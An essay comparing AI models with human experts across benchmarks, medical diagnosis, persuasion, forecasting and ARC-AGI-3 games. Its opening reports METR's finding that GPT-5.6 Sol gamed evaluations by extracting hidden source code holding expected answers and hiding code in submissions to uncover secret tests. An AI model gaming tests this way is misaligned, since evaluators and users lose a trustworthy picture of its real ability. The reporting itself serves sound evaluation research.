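In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to uncover the secret tests.

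| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. This is sensible if the user needs work done within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes may overestimate the model's ability, because finding an answer in hidden code takes a different skill from writing the program. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the interval became so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark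 scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR has since published new results for abilities that matter in AI research, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker on work that needed judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.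 Presumably a design can pass that bar without being one METR would use.

### From a score to an ability

Even a fair score measures only performance on the test, and people usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model could practise law. Riemer and Peter argue that we cannot use human exams to answer such questions about models. We can reasonably expect a student who does well on the bar exam to become a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. A model's high score shows that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not whether it can advise a nervous client.

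A fair comparison depends on validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. An exam for people can be short because many human abilities occur together. Anyone who can analyse a difficult contract can almost certainly also remember what a client said last week, so examiners don't test for that. But a model may analyse the contract perfectly and have no record of last week's conversation.

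Coding benchmarks provide some of the best evidence for this worry. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass that problem's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

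Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorized a project's original solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Near the top of the scale, an extra point may therefore reflect memory more than programming skill.

Models can also reach correct answers in ways that people don't. Language models did better than human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. In a follow-up, researchers trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order, and these models did slightly better still. This is a reason to doubt that the models read an abstract as a neuroscientist does, or that they would have a neuroscientist's other abilities, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants accurate predictions.

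Benchmark scores can be a guide to how models perform on other tasks, so Riemer and Peter go too far when they claim that for AI a test measures only performance on the test. MMLU scores largely agreed with ratings on the Arena Leaderboard, where visitors ask models whatever they like. At OpenAI, estimated success on real two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, as benchmark scores also rose. A test can therefore track real improvement even if it overstates a model's level of ability.

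A different objection is that critics judge models more harshly than they judge people. The psychologist Chaz Firestone made it in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they actually do on one occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly can still add, but when a model makes the same mistake, people often conclude that it never understood addition.

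Firestone proposes putting people and machines under the same constraints before drawing conclusions about competence. Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but an image classifier labels them as objects with high confidence. These labels do not by themselves show that the machine sees nothing like a person, because a classifier has to pick a label from a list, while a person can say that the picture looks like nothing. When Firestone and a colleague asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, participants picked the machine's label well above chance.

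The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake in comparisons between people and animals, and later applied it to neural networks. The mistake is to take human performance as the standard and exaggerate how good it is. In SuperGLUE's human baselines, for example, people scored only 89% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about short passages, but their errors weren't taken as evidence that they can't read.

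Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that some linguists have also used the same distinction to dismiss models' successes, arguing that language models merely reproduce patterns of use and lack the knowledge that underlies language. He thinks this verdict may be premature. He recommends controlling what a model learns from and intervening in its internal workings, which can show more about its competence than its answers alone.

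Firestone and Buckner are right that a failure doesn't by itself show inability. A model that fails with one wording, or when it receives a coloured grid as rows of digits, might succeed with another wording or format. But calling a failure a lapse also requires evidence. A tired accountant adds correctly after a night's sleep, and a model should likewise succeed when someone removes the supposed obstacle and leaves the problem unchanged. If it still fails, the simpler explanation is that it lacks the ability.

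Riemer and Peter are right that a success should survive changes that don't affect the problem if it is to count as evidence of wider ability. In 2024, researchers changed only the names and numbers in a set of school arithmetic problems, and models lost between 1 and 9 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered some models' scores by up to 65 points, and lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17. Such remarks might lower people's scores too, so Buckner would want to see people's results before calling the weakness peculiar to machines.

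For someone deciding whether to use a model, the reason for a failure often matters less than how often it happens. A hospital doesn't excuse a wrong dose just because the nurse knew the right one, and it has no reason to be more lenient with a model.

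## Knowledge, retrieval and breadth

Language models learn almost entirely from text that people wrote, but a model can know more than any one of those people. A model that learned from only one author could at best equal that author. Pretraining instead has it predict text by millions of authors, each of whom knows things that the others don't. A chemist can ignore bankruptcy law all her life, but a model that knew only chemistry would have a high loss on every legal document in its training data.

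Some text also contains facts that its author could not have predicted. A neuroscience paper describes an experiment and then gives the results, which the researchers learned only by running it. A model that could predict only what the researchers expected would be wrong whenever the results surprised them. A model does better if it has learned from thousands of other papers how such experiments tend to turn out.

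Bowman pointed out that later training can also reward a good answer that no person has demonstrated. In *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, thesephist argued early on that models were not yet superhuman at most tasks mainly because nobody had trained them directly to be funny or to reason like a mathematician. thesephist expected such training to make them superhuman at reasoning and search in 2023, which was probably too early.

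### Guessing the next token

Pretraining teaches language models to predict the next token. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the same task. It paid 60 people $30 an hour to work through random pieces of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Pooling people's guesses may not help much either. In an earlier experiment on a podcast transcript, 50 people together scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

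Part of the gap arises because tokens often split words where no reader would. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

Top guesses also ignore how confident a player is, and a model's training depends on the probability it gives to the correct token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers estimated them indirectly. In a second game, 54 people saw a text and two candidate tokens, one of them correct, and said how likely each was. If *y* is the correct token and *h*(*x*) is the probability that a person would give to token *x*, each answer yields a ratio *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*). All the probabilities add up to 1, so

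*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ<sub>*x*</sub> [*h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*)].

The researchers estimated this sum from a small sample of likely tokens. The estimate is rough and assumes that all players would give the same probabilities, but people again did much worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may win this game because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that they could still be poor at planning. The possibility of poor planning is a fair reason not to read too much into the game. Greater knowledge is hardly an objection here, because models trained on so much text should have it.

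### Recall, reading and search

People use "retrieval" for three abilities. A model can recall a fact from its parameters, find it in a document the user provides, or search for it with tools.

An exam without books tests recall. GPT-4 answered 81.8% of the questions on a Spanish specialist exam correctly, ranking 17th among 120 neurologists, according to *Large language models for neurology*. Newer models do better on such exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Many doctors who graduated years ago would presumably do worse on questions outside their specialty.

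A prompt can include a document that is new to the model, such as last week's contract or a patient's record. A person can read the same document, which allows a direct comparison between the two. The model reads far faster, but adding irrelevant passages to the prompt can make its answer worse.

Search adds the problem of finding the right document. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system that searches for scientific papers and follows their citations. A language model then summarises and scores each promising passage before another step writes the answer. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed the summaries.

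They tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The nine human participants had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tool and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance. Both sides could decline to answer.

| Per 100 questions | PaperQA2 | People |
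|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 68 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 22 | 8 |

(The last two human figures are approximate and were calculated from the published averages.) Skarlinski and colleagues call the system's precision superhuman because 85.2% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 73.8% for people. People gave slightly more right answers, though. The system's advantage was that it more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong, which is valuable to a scientist who has to rely on the answer.

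The same group had the system write Wikipedia-style articles on 240 human genes, each of which took about eight minutes and cost about $4.48. Experts graded 375 statements from these articles and the real Wikipedia articles, without knowing which was which. In the system's articles, 13.5% of statements cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia. The system did better than volunteers who did not know their work would be used in a comparison, but a paid geneticist might have done better than either. These results predate 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

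### Diagnosis

The best-known medical comparison no longer has "superhuman" in its title. The 2024 preprint was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but *Science* published it in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The models are OpenAI's o1 and its preview version, both from 2024.

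The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. o1 and two experienced physicians read the same text and listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could almost never tell. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

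| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was largest when the record contained least. By admission, it was ahead of the better physician by just two patients. Two physicians are even fewer than CheXNet's four radiologists, so the experiment can't place o1 within the profession. The scoring was also uncertain, because the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time.

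Other experiments in the paper compared the preview version with larger groups. On five cases about how to treat a patient, its median score was 89%, while physicians using their normal resources scored 34% and physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%. In the letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that this 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. The letter's title suggests that a scoring key may reward listing many things as well as reasoning about them. On six previously unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model also did not include significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

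Older models did no better than doctors. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes an analysis of 83 studies in which generative models averaged 52.1% accuracy and expert physicians did 15.8% better. More recent results are mixed. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, three models beat a mid-career physician overall but lost to a chief physician on reasoning questions. The study tested only those two physicians. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 29 standard cases to 21 models and found that the models were consistently weakest at listing possible diagnoses, the task on which o1 beat the Boston physicians.

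*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* makes the more basic objection that text-only tests favor the model, because a doctor can normally see how ill a patient looks and ask another question. The objection is right about the job as a whole, and Brodeur and colleagues say that their study covers only text. It doesn't undermine the narrower finding that a model can produce a better list of possible diagnoses than some experienced physicians given the same written record.

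### Predicting experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used questions whose answers were not in any document the test-taker could consult. The researchers took 200 abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and changed the results in a copy of each, for example by making a brain region's activity fall instead of rise. Test-takers had to pick the original. The models chose the version whose text they predicted better.

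Fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-reported expertise on the question raised the human average to just 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. Checks found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even then, did about as well as larger ones.

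Choosing between two given results is easier than predicting a result from nothing, and each neuroscientist answered only about six questions. Still, this is good evidence that reading widely can beat expertise at a task where expertise should help. People and models mostly found different questions hard (a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models), which suggests that they relied on different things. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the follow-up that trained models on reversed text, concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't need text to have the structure of human language.

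### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) went to unusual lengths to find strong human opponents for AI in tests of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The effects below are in points on that scale, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

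| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after coaching was not statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

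These conditions gave the AI a large advantage in speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI was therefore superhuman at persuading someone in a text conversation of fixed length, but there is no sign that it argued better per word than a champion debater.

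In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, but these results too come from text conversations rather than doorstep ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

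### Forecasting

Forecasts are a useful test of knowledge because nobody can have memorised the answers. Models overtook human forecasters only very recently. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that models would pass them by mid-2027.

Metaculus then compared ten professionals with ten of the best bots on 99 questions about events in early 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the teams using a score where zero means equal performance. The bots scored −1.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, they had scored −20.03. However, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

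In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human data in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare superforecasters with current models. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

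On September 5th an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within four months. A forecaster at one AI company thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says experts expect models to be weaker than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

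In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies argues that models have worse judgement than people but make up for it with research. A model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. As in the persuasion result, the models seem to win by bringing in more relevant information than a person has time for.

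Language models do less well against the combined judgment of many people. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the price combines the opinions of everyone who trades, and the forecasters are told that price. By August 11th, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that 442 of them did worse than the price and that none reliably beat it. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but with so many people trading, one of them might get a return like that by luck. The price also isn't purely human, because some traders now use AI.

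### What a model adds to a library

A national library and a search engine's index each contain more than any person knows, but nobody would call a library superhuman at medicine. A sceptic could say that a language model is the same kind of thing, only easier to consult.

The studies above show that a model also does something that description leaves out, which is to find the relevant passages and apply them to a new case, as a reader would. No library contained the diagnosis of a patient who had just arrived at the Boston hospital, so whoever made the diagnosis had to connect the patient's record to the textbooks. The neuroscience models had no published answer to look up. PaperQA2's human opponents had a week and a library that included everything their universities subscribed to, and they only matched its accuracy. A model does this work quickly, in every subject the library covers.

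But models also need sources to consult. On PaperQA2's questions, all but one of the systems that could search did better than leading models working from memory. A book's text also stays the same each time someone consults it, whereas models sometimes invent facts, an error that researchers call hallucination. Pretraining encourages hallucination because a plausible date is a more likely continuation of most sentences than an admission of ignorance.

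Models' error rates vary so much with the question that no single rate would be informative. The four models that took the Japanese medical examination were wrong on about 3% to 4% of well-documented textbook questions. In the gene articles, about 7% of statements had a real fault of reasoning, such as contradicting the source, compared with about 15% in Wikipedia. The other unsupported statements mostly just cited the wrong source. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The people they talked to could hardly tell, as their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

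People are not a very reliable standard of accuracy, but their errors are easier to manage than a model's. A specialist usually knows where her knowledge stops, and a colleague can often hear her hesitate, whereas a model may write a false sentence in the same tone as a true one. Luo and colleagues see the tendency to blend many half-remembered findings, which can produce such errors, as a strength in forecasting or guessing the result of an experiment, where the answer has not been written down.

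Recall can also work in one direction only. A model trained on sentences that name Tom Cruise and then his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, learns to produce her name after his, but not the reverse. GPT-4 could usually name Pfeiffer when asked who Cruise's mother was, but usually failed to name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son was. People have a milder form of the problem. They struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, for example, but someone who has learned who a woman's son is can normally answer both questions. The weakness mostly affects recall of rarely mentioned facts. It disappears if the sentence is in the prompt, and a search for either name would find that sentence.

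### An exam for nobody in particular

Humanity's Last Exam shows how well a model can do through breadth alone. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, which include translating an inscription in the ancient Syrian script Palmyrene, saying how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. Riemer and Peter report that GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%, ahead of GPT-5 at 25.3% and Grok 4 at 24.5%. Several stronger models have come out since then and have probably raised the record.

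No person could do well on this exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, so someone who answered only the mathematics questions, all correctly, would score 41%. No mathematician could do even that, because the questions come from too many specialties. A score of 38.3% is therefore almost certainly beyond any individual working from memory. But each question was written by someone who knows the answer, so if every question went to its author, the contributors would together score close to 100%, apart from mistakes in the questions. A score of 38.3% is superhuman compared with the best individual, but well below what the contributors could achieve as a group.

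Riemer and Peter attribute the rise in scores to developers optimising for the exam. That may well explain some of the rise, but models have also improved at forecasting, where there are no answers to train on in advance. The exam's creators say a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show an ability to do independent research.

The case for calling language models superhuman is therefore strongest on breadth, when they are compared with one person across many fields. No living person could pass Japan's medical examination, read Amharic election returns and compete with champion debaters on ten British policy questions. When models are compared with specialists in their own fields, the results depend on the field and the conditions. Models are clearly better at predicting neuroscience results and persuading strangers by text, have a less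 certain lead in diagnosis from written records, and roughly match the best forecasters over a few months.

The claim fails when the comparison is with all people pooled, as it did for the model in the five-field example. In practice, though, someone with a question about hummingbird tendons may not know who studies them, and might wait weeks for an expert to reply.

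## Learning tasks unlike anything in training

Wide knowledge helps with a new task only if some of it applies. A task is novel for a learner who can't do it by recalling a practised method. Few people have ever multiplied 4,817 by 396, but anyone who learned long multiplication at school can do it, so it isn't novel for them. It would be novel for a child who can only add. It is often hard to tell whether a task is novel for a language model, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows exactly what it has practised.

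### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can produce skill by supplying enough practice or by building in the method by hand. A chess engine may beat everyone alive and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* quotes his definition, which measures a system's intelligence by its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks. The efficiency depends on the system's priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of each task. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is how far the task lies from that practice.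 In outline, for each task,

efficiency = (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in question. Suppose two people reach the same level of Portuguese after 300 hours of lessons. If one of them already spoke Spanish, the other learned more efficiently, because she started with less.

People also come to new tasks prepared. Evolution equips them to see objects and recognise other creatures' goals, and then they spend years at school. Chollet's definition allows for this by counting priors and experience against people as well as machines. But nobody knows how to measure what evolution contributes and compare it with a trillion words of text, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating anyone's intelligence.

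ARC Prize tries to avoid the problem with tasks that need only "core knowledge", such as that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and that one shape can be inside another. This removes the advantage of knowing a language or school subjects. It doesn't equalise experience, because most adults have played video games and a model's training data includes text about a great many of them.

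### Familiar problems with changed rules

Researchers can also make a familiar problem new by changing one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) for eleven kinds of task. They asked models to add numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 5 + 6 is written 12. Other tasks used a programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and a form of chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped. They separately checked whether the models had understood the changed rule.

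GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9, and accuracy fell similarly on unfamiliar versions of the other tasks. The models often still did better than chance, so they weren't merely reciting, but part of their skill evidently depended on having seen the usual version many times. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 at first, but given enough time, most people who can add in base 10 could work out how to do it in base 9.

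Other tests from the same period showed how fragile these models' skills were. On one logic problem, GPT-4's accuracy fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises. Researchers also tested it on false-belief tasks, which require predicting what someone will do when they don't know that an object has been moved. GPT-4 got nearly every question right in some versions of the task and none right in two others that differed only slightly.

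Models that reason at length before answering have overcome much of this weakness. Irrelevant remarks already hurt o1-preview less than some other models, and a current model that can run code should handle base 9 easily. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 even the latest models did poorly on the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without this reasoning. Reasoning systems scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, when ARC Prize (2025) released it. Little more than a year later, by July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

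The foundation believes that some of this progress came from practice. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly translated the numbers in the grids into ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. A developer can prepare a model for the secret puzzles without seeing them. It can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those until hardly anything in the real test is novel.

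### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games made for the test. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

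To make the games novel, the designers used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for overlap between games. Two games had too much in common if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. Apart from the easy first levels, random play was supposed to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 more for its competition, and it made both sets harder than the public one, with mostly different mechanics.

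The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point ARC Prize ends the attempt. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, a model that finished only the first three, taking twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, would score 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%. A model can earn a small bonus on a level by beating the baseline, but this can't make up for levels it never finishes.

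The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished it. If two players are in the middle, ARC Prize uses the one who took more actions. At launch it used the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which is a considerably higher standard.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this score pools people together. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them independently finished every level. This selection guarantees the 100%, which doesn't mean that any one person solved every game or that everyone can solve each one. The designers tested 414 candidate games to get 135, revising or dropping any that too few people could solve. A game that only one person in five could solve would still have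 a 62% chance of being solved by at least two of ten people. Many games had six or more solvers, though. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game solved it, while six of twelve solved another.

An ordinary player scores far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official records of play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. People lose points for unfinished levels, and squaring the ratio increases their penalty for slow play.

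The best official scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The spring score, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, was slightly below the record. Astra's run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 to $21 per game, so Astra still cost far more than a person, though the ratio was much smaller than for o3's large run on ARC-AGI-1.

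Around the time of the test's release, Chollet said that a rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months, which counts as real progress by his standard. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. The model translated games into algebra and wrote down equations for reflections, which no earlier model had done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned the rules it discovered into a private shorthand, which it used to track the game and plan its moves.

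Practice may again explain part of the rise. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar ones, though nobody has shown that it did. The Decoder describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzle games. The pattern looks much like the base-9 result on a harder task, but the evidence comes from one person's benchmark and concerns Opus 5, not Astra.

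There is also some evidence from robotics, not just puzzles. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. However, the claim comes from the company that sells the model, and the model may still have been trained on related tasks.

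### The model or the model with its software

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

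| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Without the preserved reasoning, Astra did much better when it reasoned more about each move. The extra reasoning even lowered the total cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. When earlier reasoning was preserved, the amount of reasoning per move made almost no difference. Much of Astra's weakness in the Standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing its earlier reasoning.

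OpenAI had made this argument in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 played the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on those with the official harness, against 13.3% on the public ones, so its 38.3% would probably have been lower there.

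ARC Prize had good reasons to be strict. A harness can contain a person's solution to the problem, and the score then measures that person's ability rather than the model's. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write programs to search its history of play. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that strategies people had worked out on a few games didn't carry over to others, and that models could perceive the grids well enough.

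*DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that last point. It describes five text games written to imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The model's preview version had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 0.40%. In the text games, people also no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and couldn't be put into words faithfully, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the model's low score on ARC-AGI-3 may be due more to trouble with the grid than to trouble working out the rules.

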